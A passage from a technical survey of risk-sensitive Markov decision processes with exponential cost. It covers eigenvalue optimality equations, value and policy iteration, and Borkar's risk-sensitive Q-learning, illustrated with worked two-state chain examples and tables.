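(If Q rules out some paths that P allows, the left side is at least as large as the right.) By Jensen's inequality, the expectation of an exponential is at least the exponential of the expectation, so no Q can give more than J. The choice Q = P̃ attains J. By the definition of P̃, αc(x) minus the logarithm of P̃(x, y)/P(x, y) equals ln λ + ln h(x) − ln h(y). When this is summed over a path, the h terms cancel except at the ends, so the exponent is n ln λ plus a bounded term on every path. The gap in Jensen's inequality, divided by n, therefore goes to zero as n grows.

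With α = ln 2, dividing by α simply converts relative entropy to bits. Here are three choices of Q for each chain:

| Chain | Q | Average cost | Entropy charge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | P itself | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Independent | Twisted kernel | 0.667 | 0.082 | 0.585 |
| Independent | Always stay in Bad | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Persistent | P itself | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Persistent | Twisted kernel | 0.977 | 0.112 | 0.865 |
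| Persistent | Always stay in Bad | 1 | 0.152 | 0.848 |

The twisted kernels give the same values as the quadratic. The table also shows why persistence raises J so much. Staying in Bad forever has a surprisal of one bit per step in the independent chain but only 0.152 bits in the persistent one, and this crude choice of Q already gets within 0.02 of J. Persistence also explains the low certain equivalent of Howard and Matheson's taxi driver, who could get stuck with poor trips at one stand.

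The entropy charge also determines how quickly unusual average costs become improbable as a run gets longer. According to *Large Deviations Asymptotics and the Spectral Theory of Multiplicatively Regular Markov Processes* (2005), the rate for an average cost of a is the convex dual of ln λ, the maximum over α of αa − ln λ(α), and it equals Donsker and Varadhan's relative entropy. For a = 0.977, the rate is 0.077 for the persistent chain and 0.584 for the independent chain. The probability that the persistent chain spends about 97.7% of a long run of n steps in Bad therefore falls roughly like exp(−0.077n). Over a hundred steps, the exponential is about 4 in 10,000 for the persistent chain and 4 in 10²⁶ for the independent chain.

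### Choosing actions

When the agent can choose, the equation acquires a minimum. For α > 0,

λh(x) = min over a of exp(αc(x, a)) Σ P(y | x, a) h(y).

Biswas and Borkar give the standard result for finite states, which assumes that under every stationary policy the chain can reach every state from every other state. A positive solution then exists, h is unique once we fix its value at one state, and (ln λ)/α is the lowest cost any policy can achieve, even one that uses the whole history. A policy that picks a minimising action in every state achieves this cost.

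No policy can do better, because for every action a, λh(x) is at most exp(αc(x, a)) times the expected h of the next state. Repeating this inequality over n steps shows that, under any policy, λⁿh(x) is at most the expected value of exp(α × total cost) × h(final state). Since h is bounded, the expected value of exp(α × total cost) must grow at least as fast as λⁿ.

Suppose that in the persistent chain the agent can order a repair in Bad. The repair costs 1 extra for that step and raises the chance of returning to Calm from 0.1 to 0.5. An agent that minimises average cost should always order it, because the average falls from 0.5 to 0.333. Now let α = ln 2 and take h = (1, 9.217) from the policy that never repairs. The right-hand side for Bad is

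- 2 × (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 9.217) = 16.79 for waiting, and
- 4 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 9.217) = 20.43 for repairing.

Waiting attains the minimum, so never repairing solves the optimality equation and is optimal, with J = 0.865. Always repairing gives J = 1.110. The risk-averse agent turns down the repair because repairs can fail. A failed repair has probability 0.5 and a weight of 4, so a run of failures contributes a factor of 2 per step, against 1.8 for a run of waiting. A risk-averse agent may therefore refuse to pay for protection when it has to pay during the bad spells themselves. With this α, the repair is worthwhile only if it costs less than about 0.72, while an agent that minimises average cost would pay up to 2.

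Repairing is optimal until α reaches about 0.43, and waiting is optimal after that. Bäuerle and colleagues show more generally that, under their mixing conditions, the values of α for which a given policy is optimal form a countable union of closed intervals. Under the same conditions, if the average-cost problem has a unique optimal policy, that policy remains optimal for all α close enough to 0, although its value changes.

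### Maximising rewards

Donsker and Varadhan's formula turns the cost problem into a game. The agent chooses a policy to make the cost low, then an opponent chooses Q to make cost minus entropy high. If the agent instead maximises the growth rate of E[exp(total reward)], the policy and Q are both chosen to maximise the same objective, so the game becomes a single maximisation.

Anantharam and Borkar (2015), in *A Variational Formula for Risk-Sensitive Reward*, which appeared in a journal in 2017, turned this observation into a theorem. Let η be a joint distribution of a state, an action and the next state, such that the state has the same distribution before and after the step. The best growth rate is

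the maximum over η of { expected reward under η − expected relative entropy of η's next-state distribution from the true one }.

This reduces to Donsker and Varadhan's formula when only one action is available. With several actions, the set of allowed η is convex and the objective is concave, so every local maximum is global. Standard convex optimisation software can therefore solve a finite problem directly, just as linear programming solves average-reward problems. The set is convex because the distribution of the next state in η may depend on the action. It would not be convex if one player chose actions and another chose next states without seeing those actions.

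As we have seen, an agent that maximises the expected exponential of reward is risk-seeking. The problem still arises naturally in some settings, and Anantharam and Borkar give several cases:

- Staying in a region. The probability that a process stays in a given set for n steps is the expectation of a product of one-step survival probabilities. To make the process leave as slowly as possible, the agent maximises the expected exponential of the sum of their logarithms.
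- Counting. The number of paths of length n in a directed graph grows like the n-th power of the largest eigenvalue of its 0–1 matrix, and the logarithm of this eigenvalue is the highest entropy rate of any Markov chain on the graph. For strings of 0s and 1s without two adjacent 1s, the growth factor is 1.618, so such strings can carry 0.694 bits per symbol.
- Investing. Wealth V compounds, so E[Vᵏ] is the expected exponential of k times a sum of log returns.

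In the investment case, Vᵏ is a concave utility for k between 0 and 1, so an investor who maximises E[Vᵏ] is averse to risk in wealth, though risk-seeking in log wealth. More cautious investors, with utility −V⁻ᵏ, minimise E[V⁻ᵏ], which is the cost problem again. Anantharam and Borkar present their formulation as handling both signs of the risk parameter, but maximising E[V⁻ᵏ] would favour the strategy that leaves the investor poorest.

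Their theorem requires the state and action spaces to be compact, and they call removing this condition a major challenge. *A variational characterization of the risk-sensitive average reward for controlled diffusions* (2019) addresses the reward problem for continuous-time processes on all of d-dimensional space, which is not compact.

### Chains that cannot return

Average-cost theory works for any finite chain with a single recurrent group of states. The chain eventually leaves the remaining states, called transient, and never returns to them, so they do not affect the long-run average cost. Under the exponential criterion, however, transient states can determine the long-run cost.

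If we make Calm absorbing in the persistent chain, so that the chain never leaves it, and keep the 0.1 probability of escaping from Bad at each step, the average cost is 0 from both states. The tilted matrix now has rows (1, 0) and (0.2, 1.8), with eigenvalues 1 and 1.8. From Calm, J = 0. From Bad, the weighted probability of a long bad spell again grows by a factor of 1.8 per step, so J = log₂ 1.8 = 0.848. The chain no longer has a single cost for both states, and it has no positive h, because the eigenvector for 1.8 is zero at Calm and the one for 1 has entries of opposite sign.

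Biswas and Borkar quote a theorem that gives the exact condition for a finite chain to avoid this problem for every cost function. The chain must have a single recurrent group, and there must be a number m such that, from every state, the chain is certain to reach this group within m steps. Reaching it quickly on average, or eventually with probability 1, is not enough. In the example, a spell in Bad can last any number of steps, so no such m exists.

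For a particular cost function, a small α can be enough for the optimality equation to have a solution. In the example, the entropic risk of a single bad spell is finite only when α is below about 0.105. For such α, the largest eigenvalue is 1, a positive h exists, and J is 0 from both states. Biswas and Borkar report that the optimality equation for a controlled chain has a solution if α times the range of the costs is small enough and, for any two states, some policy leads from one to the other.

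When the states form several communicating groups, J from a given state is the largest J of any group that the chain can reach from there, however small the chance. Suppose that a process has a one-in-a-million chance of ending up in a state that costs 1 per step forever, and otherwise costs nothing. Its expected average cost is 0.000001, but J = 1 for every α > 0, because the logarithm of a millionth is a fixed number and vanishes when divided by n as n grows. This is hard to defend as a model of anyone's preferences. It comes from taking the limit. Over 10 steps with α = ln 2, the same process has a total entropic risk of only about 0.0015.

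In a controlled chain, the agent may therefore have to choose which groups of states remain reachable before minimising the growth rate within them. The theory of uncontrolled chains is also still developing, as *Large deviations for possibly reducible Markov chains on discrete state spaces* (2025) shows.

### Infinitely many states

With infinitely many states, J can be infinite even when the average cost is small. For example, suppose the cost at each step is the length of a queue that gains a customer with probability 0.1 and otherwise loses one, unless it is empty. The average cost is 0.125. A run of n arrivals has probability 0.1ⁿ and costs about n²/2 in total, so it contributes about 0.1ⁿ exp(αn²/2) to the expected exponential cost. This grows faster than any exponential in n, so J is infinite for every α > 0.

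Balaji and Meyn give a condition that rules this out. It asks for a nonnegative function V and constants α₀ > 0 and B such that, from every state x,

E[exp(V(next state))] ≤ exp(V(x) − α₀c(x) + B).

Where the cost is high, the chain must fall back towards cheaper states so strongly that exp(V) shrinks by a factor that grows exponentially with the cost. The queue cannot do this, because it loses at most one customer per step. If the condition holds, the chain is irreducible and aperiodic, and only finitely many states have a cost below any given level, then there is a threshold, at least α₀, such that for all α below it

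E[exp(α × total cost over n steps)] / λⁿ converges to h(x),

with an error that shrinks geometrically in n. Balaji and Meyn call this a multiplicative ergodic theorem, by analogy with the ordinary one, in which the expected total cost minus ng converges to v(x). Every irreducible, aperiodic finite chain satisfies it. For the persistent chain the limits are 0.129 from Calm and 1.189 from Bad, whose ratio is again 9.217, and the error roughly halves with each step.

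α is still restricted when costs are bounded. *Spectral Theory and Limit Theorems for Geometrically Ergodic Markov Processes* proves the multiplicative theorem only for α near 0 when the chain is known only to approach its stationary distribution geometrically fast. Some of the explicit limits on α are very conservative. One theorem in Biswas and Borkar's survey assumes that the expected time to reach a certain state is at most K from every starting state and under every policy. For costs of at most 1, it covers α up to (ln(K + 1) − ln K)/(2(K + 1)). The persistent chain satisfies the assumption with K = 10, which gives a limit of 0.0043. This is about 160 times smaller than ln 2, a value of α that causes no difficulty for that chain.

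A second problem is that the eigenvalue equation may have too many solutions. Suppose a walk on the integers steps right with probability 0.9 and left with probability 0.1, and every cost is zero. Then J = 0, and λ should be 1. But for any z > 0, the function h(x) = zˣ is positive and satisfies the equation with eigenvalue 0.9z + 0.1/z. Every number from 0.6 upwards is therefore an eigenvalue with a positive eigenvector, so positivity no longer picks out the right one. Choosing the smallest eigenvalue does not help either, because 0.6 would mean a negative long-run cost.

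The number 0.6 is the rate at which the probability of being back at the starting point decays. Balaji and Meyn show that for irreducible, aperiodic chains the corresponding eigenvalue always gives the growth rate over runs that end in a fixed finite set of states. J is computed over all runs, including those that eventually leave for good, as nearly all runs of this walk do. Biswas and Borkar describe the same two difficulties for diffusions, which are continuous-time processes driven by random noise. In their setting, infinitely many eigenvalues have positive eigenfunctions, and the smallest can be strictly below the true cost.

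The usual remedy in control problems is to assume that the cost function is near-monotone, meaning that far enough out, every action has a per-step cost higher than the optimal J. If the chain also keeps returning under every stationary policy, and some further technical conditions hold, there is a positive h for which λh(x) is at least the minimum on the right-hand side of the optimality equation, and any policy that attains this minimum is optimal. The costless walk fails both conditions, since it does not keep returning and its cost far out, 0, is no higher than J.

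## Value and policy iteration with a known model, 1972 to 2026

If the agent knows P and c, it can compute λ and h without sampling, so any failure comes from the iteration itself, not from noise. Replacing c + PV with MV in the average-cost methods does not work.

### Subtracting and dividing

Plain iteration, V ← MV, multiplies both values of the persistent chain by about 1.82 per sweep. After 1,000 sweeps they reach about 10²⁶⁰, compared with about 500 for the average-cost values. They overflow double-precision arithmetic after about 1,180 sweeps.

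The average-cost repair subtracts the value at a reference state. With Calm as the reference, the rule becomes V ← MV − V(Calm), and its only fixed point is V = 0. Starting from (1, 1), it gives (0, 1), (0.1, 1.8), (0.17, 3.16) and (0.30, 5.55), after which both values grow by a factor of about 1.757 per sweep. Their ratio settles at 18.6 instead of the correct 9.217. With Bad as the reference, the values spiral into zero, even though the choice of reference state is harmless under the average criterion.

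Subtraction worked for average costs because c + Pv passes an added constant through unchanged. M does not. Adding 1 to both values of the persistent chain adds 1 to the new value of Calm and 2 to the new value of Bad. What M does respect is scaling, since M(kV) = kMV for any number k. A factor is therefore what the normalisation has to remove:

V(x) ← (MV)(x) / V(x₀).

At a fixed point, V(x₀) equals λ, so the iteration computes the eigenvalue and eigenvector together. On the persistent chain, the value of Calm goes through 1, 1.1, 1.245, 1.415, 1.570 and 1.681, and after 20 sweeps it is within 0.00001 of 1.8217.

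This is the power method, the standard way to compute the largest eigenvalue of a matrix. In the long run, each sweep multiplies its error by the ratio of the second-largest eigenvalue to the largest, which is 0.878/1.822, or about 0.48. The corresponding factor for average-cost iteration on the same chain is 0.8, so its error shrinks more slowly. With several actions, the right-hand side includes a minimum over actions, but multiplying the input by a positive number still multiplies the output by the same number. Arapostathis and Borkar (2019), in *On the relative value iteration with a risk-sensitive criterion*, accordingly describe the method as a nonlinear counterpart of power iteration.

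Subtraction does work on the logarithms, because dividing V by V(x₀) subtracts v(x₀) from v = (1/α) ln V. Adding a constant to v adds the same constant to c + (1/α) ln Σ P exp(αv), just as it does to c + Pv. The two forms are equivalent when the model is known, but a learning rule has to estimate the expectation inside the logarithm from samples.

### Why dividing converges

Arapostathis and Borkar compare the real iteration with an idealised one that divides by the true λ. If both start from the same values, they differ afterwards only by a factor that is the same in every state, so the real iteration converges if the idealised one does. Abounadi and colleagues used the same method for average costs, where the idealised iteration subtracts the true g.

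For a fixed policy, each sweep of the idealised iteration replaces the ratio of the value to h in each state with the average of that ratio under the twisted kernel. Repeated averaging evens out all differences between states, at a rate determined by the twisted kernel's second eigenvalue, which is again 0.48 for the persistent chain.

An older line of proof measures the distance between two sets of values by the span of the difference of their logarithms, meaning its largest entry minus its smallest. Scaling either set leaves this distance unchanged. If all entries of M are positive, one sweep shrinks the distance at least by a factor known as the Birkhoff coefficient,

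(1 − √φ) / (1 + √φ),

where φ is the smallest value of M(x, y)M(x′, y′) / (M(x, y′)M(x′, y)) over all choices of states. For the persistent chain φ = (0.1 × 0.2)/(0.9 × 1.8) = 1/81, so the coefficient is 0.8. Starting from (1, 1), the actual distance to h goes from 2.22 to 1.53, 0.98, 0.58 and 0.32, which is faster than the guarantee.

If M has zeros, the coefficient can be 1, and the proof must cover several sweeps at once. The proof then requires the chain to be irreducible and aperiodic, so that a product of enough matrices has only positive entries. According to *Jacobi-like relative value iteration algorithms for ergodic risk-sensitive control of Markov chains* (Anugu, Pang and Sassone, 2026), Bielecki, Hernández-Hernández and Pliska were the first to study this iteration, in 1999. They proved that it converges at a geometric rate for finite chains with a positive probability of staying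 in the current state, whatever the state and action.

Some such condition is necessary, because on the alternating chain (p = 0) the value of Calm alternates between 1 and 2 forever. Cavazos-Cadena and Montes-de-Oca (2003) removed the condition by replacing each tilted matrix M with (1 − κ)M + κI, where I is the identity matrix and κ lies between 0 and 1. The eigenvectors and the optimal policies stay the same, and each eigenvalue λ becomes (1 − κ)λ + κ, so λ is easy to recover. With κ = 0.5, the alternating chain has eigenvalues 1.207 and −0.207, and each sweep multiplies the error by about 0.17. On the persistent chain, which doesn't need the change, the same κ slows convergence by raising this factor from 0.48 to 0.67.

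Cavazos-Cadena and Montes-de-Oca also did not assume irreducibility, only that the optimality equation has a solution. Anugu and colleagues credit them with proving a geometric convergence rate, whereas Murthy, Moharrami and Srikant (2023), in *On the Convergence of Modified Policy Iteration in Risk Sensitive Exponential Cost*, describe the result as only asymptotic.

Convergence rates took much longer to establish for infinite state spaces. Borkar and Meyn (2002) used multiplicative ergodic theorems to prove convergence for countably many states with a near-monotone cost. Arapostathis and Borkar proved it for compact spaces with positive transition densities and for diffusions. None of these proofs gives a rate. Anugu and Pang (2026), in *Exponential rate of convergence of relative value iteration algorithms for ergodic controls*, proved one for diffusions that return from far away exponentially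 fast under every control. The earlier method solves one differential equation over one long period. Anugu and Pang divide the period into windows and restart the equation in each window from the values just reached, which gives a recursion they prove is a contraction. They know of no earlier rate for infinite state spaces, for either the exponential criterion or average cost.

### Policy iteration

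Howard and Matheson solved the control problem in 1972 with policy iteration, which alternates two steps. The first evaluates the current policy by computing λ and h for its tilted matrix. The second picks, in every state, the action that minimises the right-hand side of the optimality equation for this h. Biswas and Borkar note that the 1972 paper assumes that the chain is irreducible and aperiodic under every stationary policy.

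Suppose a repair in the persistent chain costs 0.5 extra instead of 1, and again raises the chance of leaving Bad from 0.1 to 0.5. Policy iteration can start with the policy that never repairs, which has λ = 1.822 and h = (1, 9.217). In Bad, waiting scores 16.79 and repairing scores 2.828 × 0.5 × 10.217 = 14.45. The lower score is better, so the new policy repairs. It has λ = 1.613 and h = (1, 7.127). Repairing still scores lower than waiting, 11.49 against 13.03, so policy iteration stops. The change of policy reduces J from 0.865 to 0.689.

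The cost falls in every round until the method stops. Let λ and h be the old policy's eigenvalue and right eigenvector, and let M′ be the new policy's tilted matrix, with eigenvalue λ′. By construction, M′h ≤ λh in every state, with strict inequality in at least one unless the old policy was already optimal. M′ has a left eigenvector w with only positive entries, so multiplying by w gives λ′wh < λwh whenever the inequality is strict in some state. Since wh is positive, λ′ < λ. There are only finitely many ways to assign an action to each state, and none can recur, so the method stops after finitely many rounds.

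Evaluating a policy is harder than under the average criterion, where it means solving a system of linear equations in a fixed number of arithmetic operations. With exponential utility it means finding an eigenvector, and for a large matrix no fixed number of operations does this exactly. The evaluation step therefore needs its own iteration, such as the power method, which raises the question of how accurate the evaluation has to be.

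### Stopping the evaluation early

Modified policy iteration applies the new policy's tilted matrix only m times before choosing actions again. With m = 1 it is value iteration, and as m grows it approaches policy iteration. The method was well understood for discounted and average costs, but *Modified Policy Iteration for Exponential Cost Risk Sensitive MDPs* (Murthy, Moharrami and Srikant, 2023) gave the first convergence proof for the exponential criterion.

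The existing proofs do not cover modified policy iteration. The span argument fails because, after the first of the m applications, the matrix no longer belongs to the best policy for the current values. The evaluation is also inexact, so λ need not fall in every round. Murthy and colleagues instead use the ratio of new to old values in each state, (TV)(x)/V(x), where T is one application with the minimum over actions. They show that the smallest and largest ratios bound both the optimal λ and the λ of the policy that attains the minimum.

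In the example with the cheap repair, value iteration from (1, 1) gives these bounds:

| Sweeps done | Smallest ratio | Largest ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 1.245 | 1.824 |
| 3 | 1.406 | 1.694 |

The optimal value is 1.613. With the bounds, the user can see at any moment how far from optimal the current policy can be.

With m > 1, only the largest ratio is certain to improve from round to round, but this is enough for convergence. After k rounds, the largest ratio is at most a weighted average of the ratios k rounds earlier, with every weight at least some γ > 0. Since the smallest of those earlier ratios is no more than the optimal λ, the gap between the largest ratio and λ after k rounds is at most 1 − γ times what it was before.

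For every weight to be positive, the k rounds must contain enough steps for the chain to get from any state to any other, whichever policies are used. Murthy and colleagues allow (n − 1)Aⁿ + 1 steps for n states and A actions, but n − 1 are enough. With five states and three actions, that is four steps instead of 973. This is because they first apply the κ-transformation, which gives the chain a chance of staying in its current state. Under any irreducible policy, the set of states the chain may have reached then grows by at least one per step until it includes every state.

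The proof also needs values that stay bounded away from zero. Murthy and colleagues divide by the sum of all values in each round, and write that dividing by the value of a single state does not seem to work. This difficulty can only concern the proof, because multiplying all values by a positive number changes neither the minimising actions nor the ratios. Every positive normalisation therefore produces the same sequence of policies and the same bounds.

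They also make a riskier suggestion for cases where some policy makes the chain reducible, which is to mix a small probability ε of jumping to any state into every transition. They estimate the resulting loss to be of order ε. But in the earlier example where Calm is absorbing, J from Calm jumps from 0 to about 0.85 however small ε is, because the chain can now return to Bad.

The longer version of the paper adds simulations on random problems with costs between 0 and 1. Value iteration was the slowest method throughout. Policy iteration was faster than modified policy iteration only when m was very small. The running time of modified policy iteration fell as m increased, then levelled off at a fairly small m. Its advantage over the other two methods grew with the number of states and actions.

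### Guessing J and correcting the guess

Anugu, Pang and Sassone take a different route, which Dimitri Bertsekas had opened for average costs in 1998. Their method keeps a separate guess Jₖ of the long-run cost and uses it to compute the cost of a round trip from the reference state x₀:

Vₖ₊₁(x) = min over a of exp(α(c(x, a) − Jₖ)) × [P(x₀ | x, a) + Σ P(y | x, a) Vₖ(y)],

Jₖ₊₁ = Jₖ + (η/α) ln Vₖ₊₁(x₀),

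with the sum over all y except x₀ and a step size η between 0 and 1. The formula puts 1 where the value of x₀ would be, because the trip ends there. If Jₖ stayed fixed, and a fixed point existed, V(x) would converge to the smallest possible expected exponential of the sum of α(c − Jₖ) until the next visit to x₀. For the correct J, this equals 1 for a round trip from x₀. A value above 1 means that the guess is too low, and the second line raises it.

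The Jacobi-like method is named after the classical iteration for linear equations that updates all unknowns from the previous round's values. The Gauss-Seidel-like version goes through the states in order and uses each new value as soon as it is available.

Under the average criterion, two facts make the convergence proof simple. First, the value update is a contraction for any fixed guess g. On the persistent chain with Calm as the reference, the update is v(Bad) ← 1 − g + 0.9v(Bad), which multiplies every error by 0.9. Second, the fixed point changes with g at a bounded rate. On this chain it is v(Bad) = 10(1 − g), because a trip from Bad to Calm takes ten steps on average. In general, the rate lies between the shortest and longest expected return times for every g, so the map from g to the fixed point is globally bi-Lipschitz.

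Both facts fail for the exponential criterion. With α = ln 2, the fixed point for the guess J is

V(Bad) = 0.2 / (2ᴶ − 1.8),

and the formula only makes sense if 2ᴶ is above 1.8. For J at or below 0.848, the expected exponential over a bad spell is infinite, and no fixed point exists. The correct J is 0.865, so the safe region ends just below the answer. The next table shows what happens on the way there. Its last column says how much v(Bad), which is (1/α) ln V(Bad), falls per unit of J.

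| Guess J | V(Bad) | Sensitivity to J |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.865 (correct) | 9.2 | 84 |
| 0.85 | 80 | 720 |
| 0.848 or less | none | none |

The 84 at the correct J is the average length of a bad spell under the twisted kernel. Anugu and colleagues prove that every irreducible problem has such a threshold, and that the fixed point tends to infinity as the guess decreases to the threshold.

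The contraction weakens in a similar way. For a fixed J, the update of v(Bad) multiplies small errors by 0.9V/(0.1 + 0.9V), where V is the current value of Bad. This factor is 0.9 at V = 1, 0.988 at the correct value and 0.999 at V = 100, so no single number below 1 bounds it for all V.

The proof therefore replaces the global facts with local ones. Anugu and colleagues apply the worst-case formula for entropic risk to the next state's value, which makes the update additive again. The maximising transition probabilities depend on the values, but if |ln V| ≤ m in every state, each probability is at least exp(−2m) times the original, so the altered chain still reaches x₀. The update is therefore a contraction on values within this bound, in a norm that weights states by how many steps they are from x₀. The same argument bounds the altered chain's return time to x₀, and with it the sensitivity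 to J. The iterates must also stay in the region where these bounds hold, which requires small steps and a starting guess for J between the optimal J and the largest cost, such as the J of any policy.

Under these conditions, the error in J shrinks by a constant factor every round, and the values also converge geometrically. Span arguments generally guarantee a contraction only over several rounds. The theorem also does not require aperiodicity. On the alternating chain, where the dividing method never converges, the Jacobi-like method with η = 0.5 multiplies its error by about 0.71 each round.

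However, the guaranteed rate is extremely slow. For the persistent chain, with m just large enough to include the solution, the proof's contraction factor is about 1 − 1.6 × 10⁻⁹, although the true factor near the solution is 0.988. The proof also limits η to the inverse of a bound on the sensitivity, so η can be at most 1/84 here. Much larger steps work in practice. With η = 0.5 and a start at J = 1 and V = 1, the guess drops to 0.15, far below the threshold, rises to 1.15 and then spirals in towards 0.865, with the error multiplied by about 0.86 each round. Even with η close to 1, the factor falls only to about 0.71, so the power method, with a factor of 0.48, is still faster on this chain.

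### The queue and the graph

Anugu and colleagues tested the methods on two problems. In the first, a server handles a queue with room for n customers. A customer arrives with probability 0.4 per step, and the agent chooses one of six values between 0.1 and 0.9 for s, the probability of completing a service. The cost is 5 for each customer beyond the first, plus 0.25s². The table gives the number of iterations until two successive estimates of J differed by less than 0.0001.

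| n | α | Dividing | Jacobi-like | Gauss-Seidel-like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.05 | 48 | 66 | 45 |
| 40 | 0.05 | 68 | 86 | 62 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 120 | 119 | 105 |
| 40 | 0.01 | 144 | 144 | 130 |
| 20 | 0.001 | 71 | 83 | 177 |
| 40 | 0.001 | 147 | 147 | 405 |

The Gauss-Seidel-like method needs slightly fewer iterations than the other two at the two higher values of α, but far more at the lowest. With n = 60 and α = 0.001, it needs 738 iterations, compared with 276 for dividing and 277 for the Jacobi-like method. The Jacobi-like estimates oscillate around the answer, as they do on the two-state chain.

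Even the small lead is uncertain. Anugu and colleagues chose the step sizes by experiment and reduced them as the estimates began to oscillate. A smaller step brings successive estimates closer together even if they are far from the answer, so the stopping rule favours the new methods.

In the second problem, a process moves between 20 points placed at random in a disc, and the agent tries to maximise the rate at which the process leaves a set of five of them. When every point connects to every other, dividing needs 18 iterations, the Jacobi-like method 104 and the Gauss-Seidel-like method 88. On a sparser graph, dividing needs 319, the Jacobi-like method 66 and the Gauss-Seidel-like method 68. Anugu and colleagues conclude that their methods do better when there are fewer connections.

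Every action in this test has the same effect. The probability of moving to a point is proportional to its distance divided by the speed that the agent chooses, and the speed cancels when the probabilities are scaled to sum to 1. The experiment therefore involves no control problem and only compares three ways of finding the largest eigenvalue of a five-by-five matrix.

It is still informative about dividing. The process never stays at its current point, so on a sparse graph it can nearly alternate between two groups of points, which would explain the 319 iterations. The κ-transformation remedies this. With κ = 0.05, the count falls to 198, compared with 78 and 68 for the new methods. On the complete graph, the same κ reduces the count from 18 to 12.

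## The first learning rules from samples, 2001 to 2008, and their successors

When the agent knows the model, relative value iteration gives the same answer whether it uses the values v or their exponentials V = exp(αv). When the agent has only observed transitions, only the exponential form gives the right answer. The logarithmic form, which uses v, fails even though it looks like the natural one to learn from because its costs still add up.

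### Two rules that settle on the wrong number

In logarithmic form, the equation to solve is

J + v(x) = c(x) + (1/α) ln Σ P(x, y) exp(αv(y)).

A TD learner replaces the sum over next states with the one next state y it has just seen. The last term becomes (1/α) ln exp(αv(y)) = v(y), so the target is c(x) + v(y), the same as in ordinary average-cost TD. The risk parameter α has cancelled, so the agent learns the average cost whatever value of α its designer chose. On the persistent chain it converges to 0.5, with a gap of 5 between Bad and Calm, while the correct values are 0.865 and 3.20. Nothing in the run looks wrong, because the estimates converge as they should for the risk-neutral problem.

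Delétang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, give the general reason. Model-free updates need an unbiased estimate from a single sample, and the logarithm outside the expectation rules this out. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average, so the one-sample target is too low on average. Suppose the persistent chain is in Calm, with the correct estimates v(Calm) = 0 and v(Bad) = 3.20. The right-hand side of the equation is 0.865, but the one-sample target is 0 nine times out of ten and 3.20 otherwise, so its mean is 0.32.

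With a simulator, the agent could draw several next states from the same state and average exp(αv(y)) over them before taking the logarithm. This reduces the error but does not remove it. On the persistent chain, the estimate of J is 0.778 with two draws per update and 0.822 with three.

The second tempting rule feeds exp(αc) to an average-cost learner as if it were the cost, then takes the logarithm of the learned average and divides by α. Half of all steps cost 0 and half cost 1 in both versions of the chain, so with α = ln 2 the average of exp(αc) is 1.5 for both, and the rule gives log₂ 1.5 = 0.585. That is correct for the independent chain and far too low for the persistent one. The rule computes the entropic risk of a single step picked at random from a long run, so it ignores any tendency of bad steps to cluster, which is where most of the risk in the persistent chain comes from. If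 the chain alternates between its states, the rule's answer is too high.

| Rule | Alternating (p = 0) | Independent (p = 0.5) | Persistent (p = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct J | 0.5 | 0.585 | 0.865 |
| One sample inside the logarithm | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Two samples inside the logarithm | 0.5 | 0.542 | 0.778 |
| Average of exp(αc), logarithm last | 0.585 | 0.585 | 0.585 |

Karmakar and Bhatnagar (2016) also point out, in *On the function approximation error for risk-sensitive reinforcement learning*, that under the exponential criterion the agent has to learn the value function to find J. A running average of observed costs converges to the average cost by the ergodic theorem. The corresponding result for the exponential criterion is Balaji and Meyn's multiplicative ergodic theorem, whose limit has no closed form that a running average could track.

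### Borkar's Q-learning

Borkar (2002), in *Q-learning for risk-sensitive control*, avoids the bias by learning V instead of v. For a fixed policy, the update after a move from x to y is

V(x) ← V(x) + η [exp(αc(x)) V(y)/V(x₀) − V(x)],

where x₀ is the reference state. The target is now linear in V(y), so its mean is exactly (MV)(x)/V(x₀), the right-hand side of relative value iteration. As there, the division keeps the estimates from growing without limit.

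With actions, the rule keeps a table of state-action pairs and uses a fixed pair (x₀, a₀) as the reference:

Q(x, a) ← Q(x, a) + η [exp(αc(x, a)) min Q(y, b)/Q(x₀, a₀) − Q(x, a)].

As in ordinary Q-learning, the minimum over next actions b is inside the expectation, so one sampled transition is enough for an update. The reference entry tends to λ, which gives J = (ln λ)/α.

Moharrami and colleagues observe that the multiplicative Poisson equation resembles the average-cost equation with × in place of + and ÷ in place of −. Borkar's rule makes these substitutions only in the target. The step towards the target is still an ordinary weighted average of the old and new values, and Biswas and Borkar point out that stochastic approximation works by averaging. They describe the algorithm as a stochastic version of the power method for a nonlinear map.

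Suppose both estimates on the persistent chain start at 1, with α = ln 2, η = 0.1 and Calm as the reference. The chain starts in Bad and stays there for two transitions. The first target is 2 × 1/1 = 2, which moves V(Bad) to 1.1. The second is 2 × 1.1/1 = 2.2, which moves it to 1.21. In the long run, V(Calm) tends to 1.82 and V(Bad) to 16.79.

The targets are unbiased but noisy. At the correct values, a step from Calm produces a target of 1 with probability 0.9 and 9.22 with probability 0.1. The mean is 1.82 and the standard deviation is 2.47, so the noise in a single target is larger than the value being estimated.

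### The limiting equation

If all entries update at the same pace and the steps are small, the estimates follow

dV/dt = MV/V(x₀) − V.

For the two-state chain, let s be V(Calm) and r the ratio V(Bad)/V(Calm). For the persistent version the equation becomes

ds/dt = 0.9 + 0.1r − s,

dr/dt = (0.2 + 0.9r − 0.1r²)/s.

The bracket in the second line is positive when r is between 0 and 9.217, zero at 9.217 and negative above it, so every positive starting ratio moves towards 9.217. The reference value s affects only how fast this happens. Once r has settled, the first line moves s towards 0.9 + 0.1 × 9.217 = 1.8217, which is λ.

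The general proof has the same two parts. The first, as with a known model, uses an idealised equation that divides by the true λ. If every estimate is at least m times its correct value, that remains true, because M (or its version with a minimum) preserves inequalities and scales with its input. The smallest ratio of estimate to correct value therefore never falls, and the largest never rises. If the chain can reach every state from every other, the two ratios converge to the same number, so the estimates converge to a multiple of the correct values.

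The solution of the actual equation follows the idealised path y, but with all entries multiplied by a common factor k and with time running at a different speed. The factor obeys dk/dt = λ/y(x₀) − k, so it converges when y does. Abounadi and colleagues did not need to rescale time for average costs. According to the abstract of Borkar's paper, most of the work in proving convergence with probability 1 was analysing these differential equations.

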